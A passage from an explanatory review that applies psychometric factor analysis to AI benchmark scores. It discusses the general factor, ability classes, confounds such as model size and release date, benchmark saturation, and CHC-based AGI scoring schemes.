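| | Fluid reasoning | Quantitative | Reading | Domain knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | 0.55 | | | |
| Quantitative | 0.58 | 0.67 | | |
| Reading | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.91 | |
| Domain knowledge | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

The fluid reasoning tests correlate more strongly with the tests of every other class than with one another. For example, HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short scene, correlates at 0.95 with WinoGrande, a reading test, but at only 0.45 with the elementary mathematics test in its own class. Reading and domain knowledge have a heterotrait-monotrait ratio of 0.99, so they are practically one class. Only the quantitative tests are somewhat distinct, with ratios of 0.81 against reading and 0.86 against domain knowledge.

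Ilić and Gignac's final model was a bifactor model with a general factor, which accounted for 65.6% of the variance, and one group factor, shared by the reading and domain knowledge tests. To make the model fit, they added three links between pairs of similar tests. They made these changes after seeing the data, so the group factor is a hypothesis to test on new AI models.

The average correlation of 0.73 is well above the 0.45 to 0.50 typical of human tests. Reliability explains part of the gap. The twelve tests had a median reliability of 0.97, compared with perhaps 0.75 to 0.80 in practice for the short tests in the Wechsler battery. Correcting for unreliability raises the human average to about 0.6 and the AI average to about 0.75. The choice of tests probably explains some of the remaining gap, because nine of the twelve came from a single benchmark, MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice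 exam questions. None of the twelve measured visual processing, short-term memory or speed.

### The general factor in newer models

Newer models and harder benchmarks also produce a large general factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. They used principal axis factoring, which counts only the variance that benchmarks share, so this figure isn't inflated as it would be for a first principal component.

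The ten loadings ranged from 0.77, for Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects, to 0.94, for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The two benchmarks that test agents, which are models that use software to carry out tasks in several steps, had loadings of 0.83 and 0.82, about the same as the question-and-answer benchmarks. Squaring a loading gives the share of a benchmark's variance due to the general factor, here about 59% to 88%. In human test batteries, *g* accounts for about 33% of a subtest's variance on average.

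*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, applies principal component analysis to the data behind an index of 39 benchmarks, a wider mix that includes tasks with images and video. The first component captured about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, ranging from 0.19 to 0.30 for the twelve most important benchmarks.

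The figure of one half is lower than 75% even though principal components tend to overstate the general factor. A likely reason is that the lower figure covers a wider range of tasks. Few models have taken every benchmark, so Epoch AI filled each gap with a weighted average from the five most similar models. These estimates follow the pattern of the scores around them, which probably raises the figure by making the first component look larger.

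A strong general factor can also come from a narrow set of tasks. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six areas of creativity and found a single factor that explained 81.5% of the variance. The factor still explained 76.8% after the researchers controlled for fluid reasoning. This supports their conclusion that creativity is more than fluid reasoning, but it does not show that the factor is separate from everything else that makes some models better than others, such as knowledge. The Cattell Culture Fair Test has the same problem in people.

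The positive manifold is well supported in AI models. It appears across 29 early models and 156 recent ones, in both exam questions and agent tasks. The exact size of the general factor is much less certain because each study used different benchmarks and a different method.

### One ability or many improvements at once

As in people, a general factor in AI models doesn't have to come from one underlying ability. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In the "deep" case, a single ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" case, models have many separate abilities that developers must work on individually, but developers improve them all at about the same time because customers want models that can do many things.

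Both cases produce almost the same benchmark scores. The difference matters for future progress, because in the contingent case developers would have to work on each improvement separately.

Epoch AI found a hint about this in the second principal component. Benchmarks in which a model operates a computer, does office work or plays the factory-building game Factorio were at one end. The hardest problems of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, were at the other, along with two benchmarks on video and visual physics. The five models with the highest scores on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

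The component therefore seems to reflect what developers chose to work on. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and this did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI treats this as only slight evidence for the contingent case, partly because the component was barely larger than chance would produce. An unusual benchmark that no developer had trained for would be a better test, but it is hard to know what is unusual for a model without knowing its training data. The models' size and release date may also explain much of the general factor.

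### Factors that belong to single benchmarks

Other researchers have analysed answers to individual questions instead of total scores. This can show whether questions from the same benchmark have something in common beyond the general factor.

Hardy and colleagues used data on more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on Hugging Face. They compared six possible structures for the six benchmarks on it, fitting each one many times to random samples of questions. They measured how far each structure was from the observed correlations, where lower is better. They also measured how well it predicted answers they had held back, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

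| Structure | Misfit | Prediction of held-back answers |
|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated benchmark factors | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| General factor above six benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Six correlated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| General factor plus six separate benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| The same, with the benchmark factors correlated | 0.04 | 0.77 |

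The two structures with correlated benchmark factors fit the correlations well but predict new answers badly because they overfit, meaning they are flexible enough to also fit chance patterns in the data. The researchers preferred the bifactor structure in the fifth row, which does well on both measures.

This supports a general factor together with something specific to each benchmark. The specific part may not be an ability, because questions from one benchmark usually share a format, an author and a way of scoring as well as a subject. Hardy and colleagues also found that some pairs of questions remained correlated under every structure they tried, so benchmark scores contain errors that are not random.

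In *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference*, Huang and Gu (2026) applied a related method to 5,055 models and 858 questions from six older benchmarks. They kept three factors. Questions from GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, had the highest loadings on the first factor, which they called quantitative reasoning. HellaSwag and WinoGrande dominated the second, which they called procedural commonsense. The third, misconception resistance, was associated with TruthfulQA, whose questions test whether models repeat popular errors.

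The three factors are named as if they were abilities, but two of them each depend mainly on a single benchmark. To meet Campbell and Fiske's requirements, misconception resistance would need a second test in a different format that correlates with TruthfulQA. The second factor has slightly better support because it covers two benchmarks, the same two that correlated at 0.95 in Ilić and Gignac's data. In both benchmarks, however, models choose between ready-made completions of a text, so the shared format could explain the correlation.

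Huang and Gu's result isn't evidence against a general factor, because they used a rotation that keeps the factors uncorrelated, as Thurstone did in the 1930s. Such a rotation spreads any general factor across the other factors.

For each factor, they also calculated the range of ranks that each of the five leading models could plausibly have. Many of these ranges covered dozens or even hundreds of positions, and all of them included first place, so 858 questions were not enough to show which model was best on any of the three factors.

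### Rules for how many factors to keep

The studies disagree about the number of factors partly because they used different rules for deciding when to stop adding them.

Parallel analysis is the most common rule for deciding how many components to keep. It uses eigenvalues, which measure how much variance each principal component captures, in units of one test's variance. In the earlier example of three verbal and three spatial tests, the total variance is 6 and the first two eigenvalues are 3.1 and 1.3. The researcher creates many tables of random numbers with as many rows and columns as the real data, and keeps a component only if its eigenvalue is larger than those from the random tables. In *AGC-Bench*, the first eigenvalue was 4.89 and random tables rarely gave more than 1.53, so the factor was clearly not due to chance.

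The result depends on how many models are tested. In random data on six tests, the second eigenvalue is about 1.1 with 500 test-takers and about 1.3 with 30. A researcher would therefore detect the spatial and verbal classes in the example with a large sample, but would probably miss them with only 30 test-takers.

A strong general factor makes this rule worse at finding classes, even in large samples. In Epoch AI's data on 17 benchmarks, the median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks of different categories. Suppose there are two categories with three benchmarks each, and these figures hold exactly. The eigenvalues are then:

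first: 1 + 2 × 0.79 + 3 × 0.68 = 4.62

second: 1 + 2 × 0.79 − 3 × 0.68 = 0.54

The second eigenvalue in random data is about 1 or more, so parallel analysis would keep one factor no matter how many models the researcher tested. The two categories are real in this example, but three benchmarks in each are too few to detect them. With *k* benchmarks in each category, the second eigenvalue is 0.21 + 0.11*k*, which exceeds 1 only when *k* is at least 8. Three of each are enough for the verbal and spatial tests.

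This matters for the ten benchmarks of Haznitrama and colleagues. Three of them test programming or command-line work, and several other kinds of task have only one benchmark each. Parallel analysis would show a single factor if there were no ability classes, but also if there were classes with too few benchmarks to detect.

Other rules for choosing the number of factors are based on how well the factors reproduce the correlations. Using these rules, Ilić and Gignac rejected a single factor, although parallel analysis had suggested one. They note that parallel analysis gives the wrong number in about a quarter of cases. Burnell and colleagues found three factors with the Hull method, which balances improvement in fit against the complexity of each extra factor. Huang and Gu chose three factors because the results were stable and easy to interpret when they split the data at random. Stability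 is a useful check, but ease of interpretation is a matter of judgement.

Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because three factors and one general factor can both describe the same data. Burnell and colleagues let their three factors correlate, which allows for a general factor above them. A general factor with loadings of about 1.0 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.43 for language modelling would reproduce all three correlations. These loadings are very rough because they are based on 29 models.

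The mix of tasks matters as much as the rule. Only the study by Burnell and colleagues found a language modelling factor, and it included four language modelling tasks. The other studies had no next-word prediction tasks, so they could not have found this factor. The *ADELE technical blog*, which describes a method for evaluating AI models, attributes such conflicts to test collections that don't cover enough of the relevant abilities. Psychologists needed decades to assemble a suitable range of tests for people, and AI models may need a different range.

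### How far the classes resemble human ones

Scores on benchmarks of the same kind correlate slightly more than scores on benchmarks of different kinds. Epoch AI's median correlation is 0.79 within categories and 0.68 between them, a ratio of about 0.86. For human subtests, the averages are 0.48 and 0.37, a ratio of about 0.77. Both ratios are rough, and Epoch AI required only five shared models for each pair of benchmarks. They suggest that AI ability classes exist but are less distinct than human ones.

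Evidence that these are the same classes as in people is weak. Ilić and Gignac made the most direct attempt to find CHC classes, and none of the four appeared as a separate factor. They argue that their result partly matches the human pattern, because reading and domain knowledge, which merged in their results, are also hard to tell apart in people. The two correlated at 0.91 in a study of 6,701 schoolchildren. This argument is reasonable, but a pair of abilities that merges in both AI systems and people is weaker evidence that the classes are the same than a pair that separates in both.

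Mathematics is the best candidate for an ability class separate from verbal ability. Of Ilić and Gignac's four groups of tests, the quantitative group was the most distinct. The quantitative and reading tests were all multiple choice, so answer format can't explain the difference. But if there is a mathematical ability, it should also link scores on mathematics tests with different formats. GSM8K consists of school word problems, and models have to write their own answers. Its average correlation is 0.70 with the three multiple-choice mathematics tests and 0.73 with the three domain knowledge tests, and correcting for measurement error only makes the two about equal. Models that do well on GSM8K are therefore no more likely to stand out in mathematics exams than in tests of law or medicine.

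Fluid reasoning has not had a fair test. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that their measures of it were acceptable at best, since two were mathematical and none used figure puzzles such as Raven's matrices. They also could not study visual processing, because they expected text-only models to be unable to solve visual problems.

Many newer models accept images, and vision may turn out to be the clearest class. Epoch AI's second component has video and visual physics at one end and computer use at the other. Haznitrama and colleagues compared ten models and found that scores on figure matrices correlated at only 0.09 with the average of eleven standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few to establish a class, and a low correlation on one test could have other causes, such as trouble reading the picture.

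## Model size, release date and the choice of benchmarks

The general factor in AI scores is large in every study so far, but its cause is unclear, partly because AI models differ in ways that the people in a psychologist's sample don't. Some models are hundreds of times larger than others, and the newest benefit from years of research done after the oldest were built. Psychologists would face a similar problem if they tested children aged 5 to 15 together. Older children have larger vocabularies and sprint faster, so the two abilities would correlate strongly, and factor analysis would find a "general ability" that mostly reflected age. Psychologists avoid this by comparing children of the same age.

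### Why scores rise together

A language model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. More parameters let a model store more facts and capture more complicated patterns, and developers usually train larger models on more text. That text covers nearly every subject, so the gains appear in law, arithmetic and programming at once. If size correlates at 0.7 with each of two benchmarks and nothing else connects them, the benchmarks correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

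Ilić and Gignac found that the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters across 577 models, and at 0.62 when they used ranks. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that. The squared correlations are 29% and 38%, so most of the differences between models on the general factor came from something other than size.

Release date has a similar effect, because later models benefit from newer data and better training methods, which help with many tasks. Krakauer fitted a straight line of score against date for each benchmark. Date accounted for 47% of the variance in scores on GSM8K (school word problems) and 72% on GPQA Diamond (graduate science questions). Its correlations with the two benchmarks are therefore about 0.69 and 0.85, which would make the benchmarks correlate at about 0.58 even if they had nothing else in common.

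Most developers also train their models on overlapping collections of web text. Text that goes into every model can't create a correlation by itself, because a correlation depends on differences between models. But developers differ in how much text they use and how well they filter it. A model trained on more of the web gets more text about law, medicine and programming, so it can do better in all three without any of these abilities helping the others.

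Many models share an ancestor as well as training data. Fine-tuning trains a finished model a little further, and the result keeps most of its parent's strengths and weaknesses. *TokenPrint* (2026) traces such links by comparing numerical "fingerprints" of models. The average similarity was 0.332 between fine-tuned models and their parents (based on only three pairs), 0.349 between models trained on identical data, and 0.166 between unrelated models.

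A leaderboard with three parent models and a hundred close descendants of each has about 300 rows, but hardly more than three of them are independent. With three independent points, two unrelated benchmarks correlate above 0.9 by chance about one time in seven. If the parent of a large family happens to be good at both chemistry and chess, its descendants will be too, and the two skills can falsely appear to form an ability class. Descendants do change in some ways, however. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which covers two million models on Hugging Face, found that large base models tend to support many languages, while their fine-tuned descendants usually list one or a few.

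Finally, developers know which benchmarks their customers look at and can keep improving a model until it does well on all of them. This is Epoch AI's "contingent" case. Leaked test questions can have the same effect, because a larger training set is more likely to contain the questions and answers of many benchmarks, and a model may gain on all of them by memorising.

These explanations aren't all alternatives to a general ability. If size improves one capacity that every task uses, then size causes the general ability. Size is a rival explanation only if it improves many separate abilities at once. Adjusting the scores for size removes its effect in both cases, so the adjustment can show how much of the general factor is associated with size but not which case is true.

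### Removing the effect of size

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argued that the general factor is mostly a proxy for model size. Kearns used data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, as Hardy and colleagues did, but studied 19 tasks within one of its benchmarks, BIG-Bench Hard. The tasks are multiple-choice puzzles, such as detecting sarcasm or working out what shape a piece of drawing code produces. Complete results were available for 4,395 models.

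Kearns used rank correlations, which compare the models' positions in two rankings and ignore the distances between their scores. The average correlation was 0.64. The highest, 0.93, was between two tasks that involve looking up the attributes of listed objects. The lowest, 0.11, was between a task on sports knowledge and a logic puzzle about who is lying.

To remove the effect of size, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve of score against size for each task and kept only the difference between each model's score and the curve. The curves accounted for 12% to 52% of the variance. The average correlation between these differences was 0.48, about three quarters of the original average. The first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from about 62% to 49% of the total variance in 19 tasks. This suggests that size strengthens the general factor but doesn't create all of it.

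Kearns's stronger claim comes from a separate analysis with five factors, which could correlate. One version used the original scores and ignored size. The preferred version made two changes at once, adding size as an influence on every factor and transforming the scores. The transformation is

new score = log((score − guessing rate) ÷ (1 − score))

apart from a rescaling for each task. It allows for guessing and stretches the scale near the top. On a task with five answer options, where guessing gives 20%, an improvement from 90% to 95% counts about three times as much as one from 50% to 55%.

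The table gives the largest factors' shares of the common variance, meaning the variance that the tasks share:

| Scores | Size included | Shares of the largest factors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 72%, 16% |
| Transformed | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |
| Transformed | No | 41%, 37%, 14% |

Kearns compared the first two rows and concluded that a general factor like the one Ilić and Gignac found is best explained as a proxy for size. The third row undermines this conclusion, because the shares with transformed scores and no information about size are almost the same as in the preferred version. The transformation therefore seems to have split up the dominant factor. Kearns doesn't give the shares for the fourth combination, original scores with size included, which would show the effect of size by itself.

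Statistical measures that weigh fit against complexity favoured including model size. This shows that size helps to account for the scores, but not that it replaces a general factor. In the preferred version, size also accounted for 38%, 55% and 42% of the variance in the three largest factors. Because size influences all three, it makes them correlate with one another, so the statistical model still contains something like a general factor, which size partly represents.

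The three factors may also reflect how difficult the tasks are more than which abilities they require. Scores on the first factor, which covers tasks such as counting objects, begin to rise in fairly small models. Scores on the second, which covers sarcasm and logical deduction, rise later, and scores on the third, which covers puzzles with many steps, are high mostly in the largest models. Easy tasks separate weak models from one another and hard tasks separate strong ones, so tasks of similar difficulty can correlate more strongly with each other than with easier or harder tasks, even if all of them draw on the same ability.

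Kearns also tested whether the preferred version predicts scores on a new task. For each of the 19 tasks, Kearns estimated the factors from the other 18, fitted the link between those factors and the remaining task on the lowest 80% of scores, and predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for a method that uses principal components. This difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it comes from a single task about sequences of events. Predicting from size alone gave a much larger error of 3.561.

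### Removing the effect of release date

Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks. Only 42% of the model-benchmark pairs have scores, because old benchmarks go out of use and new ones did not exist when the early models appeared. Nineteen models had scores on all five core benchmarks, which were MMLU, GSM8K, GPQA Diamond, MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (programming problems). The first principal component captured 90% of the variance in these five. After Krakauer subtracted the trend over time from each benchmark, the first component still captured 77%.

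If all five benchmarks correlated equally, the first component's share of the variance would be (1 + 4 × correlation) ÷ 5, so a share of 90% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.87 and 77% to about 0.71. All ten correlations between the benchmarks were still positive after the adjustment. The improvement in later models therefore leaves much of the general factor among these models unexplained.

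Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, made a similar adjustment with newer models. Zhu used scores published by July 2026 by the testing company Artificial Analysis, which runs every model in the same way and so removes differences between developers' own tests. Ninety-six entries had scores on all twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work or tasks with software tools. In a three-factor analysis, the first factor explained 74.5% of the common variance, and release date accounted for about half of the differences between models on that factor. Removing the date trend cut the first factor's share to 59.6%.

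The drop of 14.9 percentage points is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5.3-point rise to a 32.7-point fall. It narrowly missed the 15-point threshold for a sizeable effect that Zhu had set before the analysis. Zhu chose that threshold believing that a correction for size had lowered Kearns's shares from 72% to 41%, but later acknowledged that this was a misreading.

Some of the 96 entries were the same model with different settings for how long it reasons before answering. When Zhu kept only the best entry for each model, 89 entries remained and the first factor's share rose to 90.2%, so the extra versions had made the general factor look smaller. Removing the date trend then cut the share by 24.1 points. The share is an unreliable measure of the general factor's size, because it changed by 16 points when the sample shrank by seven entries.

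Transforming the percentage scores raised the first factor's share to 91.8% in Zhu's data, whereas a similar transformation went with a fall from 72% to 41% in Kearns's data. The effect of a transformation seems to depend on where a benchmark's scores lie. On several of Zhu's benchmarks, most scores were near zero while a few models did much better.

Zhu also adjusted for the computation used in training, which was known for 58 models. In this group, adjusting for date alone cut the first factor's share by 16.5 points, but adjusting for both date and computation cut it by only 9.3. Adjusting for both can have a smaller effect because the share compares the first factor with the other two, which an adjustment can also shrink. These results don't suggest that computation explains anything about the general factor that date doesn't.

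Adjusting for date has the same limitation as adjusting for size. Later models are better, as Zhu points out, so the adjustment removes real progress along with anything that merely accompanies it. The adjusted figures show how models of about the same age differ, which is useful to someone choosing between current models, but they don't show whether progress over the years came from one improvement or many.

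### Whether the general factor is shrinking

Krakauer also divided the models into four periods and calculated the first component's share in each, using four of the core benchmarks:

| Period | Models | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer describes this as the rise and fall of the general factor. In the second period, developers all built larger models and trained them on more data, so their models improved at everything together. Later they specialised, for example in models that reason at length before answering or use tools.

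There is too little data to establish that the first component's share of the variance fell. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models to remove any real correlation, the first component still accounted for at least 64% of the variance about one time in twenty. The last period has only four models, so chance would produce that figure even more often. On the five core benchmarks, the share fell from 92% to 77% between the second and third periods, but each figure comes from only seven models. With seven models, a correlation of 0.71 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.95.

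Krakauer argues that the trend over time can't explain this decline, because a six-month period leaves little room for one. That is true of the third period, but the second lasted over a year, and scores on MATH were rising by 34 percentage points a year. So some of the 92% may reflect the trend. Zhu's newer data don't show a collapse either. The first principal component captured 79.4% of the variance in twelve benchmarks in mid-2026, although that sample also mixes models of different ages.

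### Correlations that have to be negative

If the general factor hides specialisation, removing it should reveal which abilities go together. Krakauer subtracted the first component from the five standardised benchmark scores and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as a trade-off in which models gain one ability at the expense of another.

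Most of this result is arithmetic. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so subtracting it is almost the same as subtracting each model's own average. Suppose a model's standardised scores are 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0. Its average is 1, and the remainders are 1, 0, 0, 0 and −1, which add up to zero. The same is true for every model. If the remainders always add up to zero, their sum has no variance. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the sum of the covariances, so with five equal variances and ten pairs

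5 + 2 × 10 × average correlation = 0

and the average correlation must be −0.25. With *k* benchmarks it must be −1 ÷ (*k* − 1). Krakauer's −0.24 is almost exactly what this calculation requires, so it is not evidence of a trade-off.

The differences between pairs are more informative. The remaining correlation was 0.59 between MATH and GPQA Diamond, 0.53 between GSM8K and HumanEval, and −0.80 between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. The first two pairs also stood out when only the time trend was removed from the scores, which does not force any correlation to be negative. MATH then correlated with GPQA Diamond at 0.86, and GSM8K with HumanEval at 0.90. The four correlations between the two pairs averaged about 0.56, which gives a heterotrait-monotrait ratio of about 0.64, well below the usual cut-offs.

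This looks like two ability classes, which Krakauer calls reasoning and execution. But MATH and GPQA Diamond are also much harder than GSM8K and HumanEval, so difficulty could produce the same pattern, as it could in Kearns's data. The remaining correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond was also unstable, at 0.92 in the second period and 0.13 in the third.

### Benchmarks that every model passes

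If every model gets every question on a benchmark right, the scores have no variance. The benchmark's correlation with other benchmarks is then undefined, because the calculation would divide by a standard deviation of zero, and it can't have a loading on any factor. A factor analysis therefore can't show the ability that the benchmark tests, even though every model has it.

The effect begins well before scores reach 100%. Suppose two benchmarks measure exactly the same ability, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the benchmarks correlate at 100 ÷ (100 + 4), or 0.96. If the standard deviation of the true scores shrinks to 2 points, the correlation falls to 0.50, and at half a point it is only 0.06. So an ability class can seem to disappear even while all the abilities in it improve.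 This may explain some of the apparent fall in Krakauer's general factor, since the average score on the five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80% between the second and third periods. A similar narrowing complicates Spearman's law of diminishing returns in people.

Companies may narrow the range further because, as Kearns points out, they might release only models that do well in internal tests. The table would then lack the weaker models that would make differences visible.

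Saturation is the usual name for this loss of differences between the best models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured it in 60 text benchmarks. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the random error expected in that gap, which depends on the number of questions. The saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is this ratio. It is 1 when the top five scores are identical and approaches 0 when the gap is large compared with the error. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated.

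That count depends on an assumption about error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, the researchers used the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. Suppose the best and fifth best models score 94% and 92% on 1,000 questions. The saturation index is then 0.91 (very high) with the square root, but 0.05 (low) with all 1,000 questions. The researchers found that such changes hardly affected the order of the benchmarks, but only about a fifth of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the count of 29.

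Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. Older benchmarks may be more saturated because developers train toward familiar tests, but the data can't confirm this. Keeping the questions secret did not seem to reduce saturation, although only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Akhtar and colleagues also note that saturation can be good news, because it may mean that models have mastered the task.

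Developers eventually stop reporting scores on saturated benchmarks. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), several leading models have passed 90% on MMLU, and the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 published no score on it. A missing score doesn't prove saturation, since developers may also leave out a test over its cost or an unflattering result. Because the set of reported benchmarks changes from year to year, a general factor from 2023 and one from 2026 summarise different tests.

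Models that all answer a question correctly may still differ in how they reach the answer. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes methods for estimating ability from such questions, including one in which a judge compares pairs of the models' transcripts. The researchers first counted a question as saturated if the three strongest reference models solved it, then raised the number to eight. The pairwise method's advantage shrank as the number rose.

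### How the choice of benchmarks affects the general factor

The general factor also depends on which benchmarks researchers include, just as in humans it depends on which tests are in the battery. All ten benchmarks that Haznitrama and colleagues used had high loadings. They regard this partly as a weakness of current testing, because many popular benchmarks may measure the same thing.

Ilić and Gignac used only text benchmarks, which may also explain why the scores in their data correlate more strongly than human test scores do. They note that the verbal tests in the Wechsler battery, which are a closer match to text benchmarks, correlate at 0.55 to 0.60, still below their own average of 0.73. After correction for unreliability, however, the Wechsler correlations rise to between about 0.7 and 0.8, while the benchmark average rises only to about 0.75.

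## AI test batteries built on human ability classes

One way to avoid a narrow choice of benchmarks is to start from a list of human abilities and test AI systems on every one. Researchers who do this treat general intelligence as coverage of these abilities. Their results can show which abilities a system lacks, but not whether the listed abilities form classes in AI systems, because the researchers choose the classes before testing.

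### Ten abilities with equal weight

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". The group, which includes McGrew, adapted the CHC taxonomy into ten components. Each is worth 10 points out of 100:

| Component | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
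| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic up to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise a story heard the day before | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
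| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Write down what a speaker says | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy a passage against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each component's ten points are divided among its narrow abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, induction is worth 4 points, deduction 2, theory of mind (working out what other people believe or want) 2, planning 1 and adaptation (discovering an unstated sorting rule from feedback) 1. GPT-5 got half the points for induction, none for adaptation and full marks for the rest, for a total of 7.

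Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks but don't supply a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system with the best tests available at the time, and the researchers advise rewording questions to catch systems that have memorised the answers. The definition therefore stays usable when systems reach top scores on existing tests or when questions leak. However, two graders can give the same system different totals, a drawback the researchers accept.

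GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Vision and hearing accounted for 10 of those points, because GPT-4 was graded as unable to see or hear. Mathematics and reasoning accounted for another 13, and general knowledge for only one, since GPT-4 already had 8 out of 10 in that category.

These totals describe models from 2023 and 2025, and the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores for only those two in August 2026. The reasoning score is probably the most out of date. The researchers associate on-the-spot reasoning with tests such as ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles whose rules the solver has never seen. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), the winning score in an annual contest on the second version of these puzzles rose from 24% to 91% in one year. The contestants built their systems for the puzzles, so the jump doesn't show that general-purpose models improved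 as much, but 57% is still best read as a figure for the autumn of 2025.

The total also depends on how finely the list divides each ability. Memory has three of the ten components, and GPT-5 does badly on all three. If storage and retrieval were merged, leaving nine equally weighted components, GPT-5's total would rise from 57% to 61%. Merging general knowledge with reading and writing instead would lower the total to 53%. The second merger is defensible because reading and domain knowledge were practically one class in Ilić and Gignac's data on AI models. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weightings would be reasonable.

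### Jagged profiles

GPT-5 had a jagged profile, with full marks in mathematics and none in long-term memory storage. Such extreme contrasts are rare in people because those who score high on one ability tend to score high on others (the positive manifold), though uneven profiles are common.

A model's ability can also be uneven within a single subject. In a February 2026 speech, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that models which reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad still make mistakes on elementary questions. Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) also quotes Hassabis describing models as "kind of frozen and put out into the world", because they stop learning once their developers release them. This weakness is why GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage.

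AI developers can work around some of the gaps. They can give a model a very long text, such as all the files of a software project, so that it doesn't need to remember them from an earlier session. They can also connect it to a search engine to make up for its unreliable recall of facts. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create a brittle illusion of generality. Processing long texts takes a lot of computation, for example, and they think the method fails for work that builds on days or weeks of experience.

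The objection is strongest for tasks of that length. For shorter tasks, a system that looks up a fact may serve its user as well as one that remembers it, much as a doctor with a reference book does. Whether a workaround counts as having the ability depends partly on what the tester chooses to measure, and that choice affects how much a zero should count in the total.

### Four ways to combine the scores

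Hendrycks and colleagues add up the component scores, which is equivalent to averaging them, but warn that the total could mislead. A system could score 90% overall but zero on memory storage, and this kind of amnesia would seriously impair it. They therefore recommend reporting the score for each component alongside the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes changing the rule for combining the scores instead. An ordinary average lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another, a property called compensability. Fourati uses a family of averages in which a single number, *p*, controls how far this is possible:

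overall score = (average of each score raised to the power *p*)^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores. With *p* = −1, it is the harmonic mean, *n* divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals. As *p* approaches −∞, the result approaches the lowest score.

Suppose a system scores 90, 90, 90, 90 and 10 on five abilities. The four rules give very different results:

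- arithmetic mean: (90 + 90 + 90 + 90 + 10) ÷ 5 = 74
- geometric mean: fifth root of (90 × 90 × 90 × 90 × 10) = 58
- harmonic mean: 5 ÷ (4/90 + 1/10) = 35
- minimum: 10

The rules also differ on which improvement is worth most:

| Rule | Original profile | Weak ability rises from 10 to 20 | One strong ability rises from 90 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 74 | 76 | 76 |
| Geometric mean | 58 | 67 | 59 |
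| Harmonic mean | 35 | 53 | 35 |
| Minimum | 10 | 20 | 10 |

Each rule suits a different assumption about how abilities combine. The arithmetic mean treats general intelligence as an index of separate abilities. If each task needs only one of the five abilities, each ability is needed equally often, and each score is the percentage chance of success on tasks that need that ability, the system would succeed on an average of 74% of tasks.

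The geometric mean suits tasks that need every ability at once. If all five have to work, the system's chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 6.6%. A system with 58% on all five would have the same chance.

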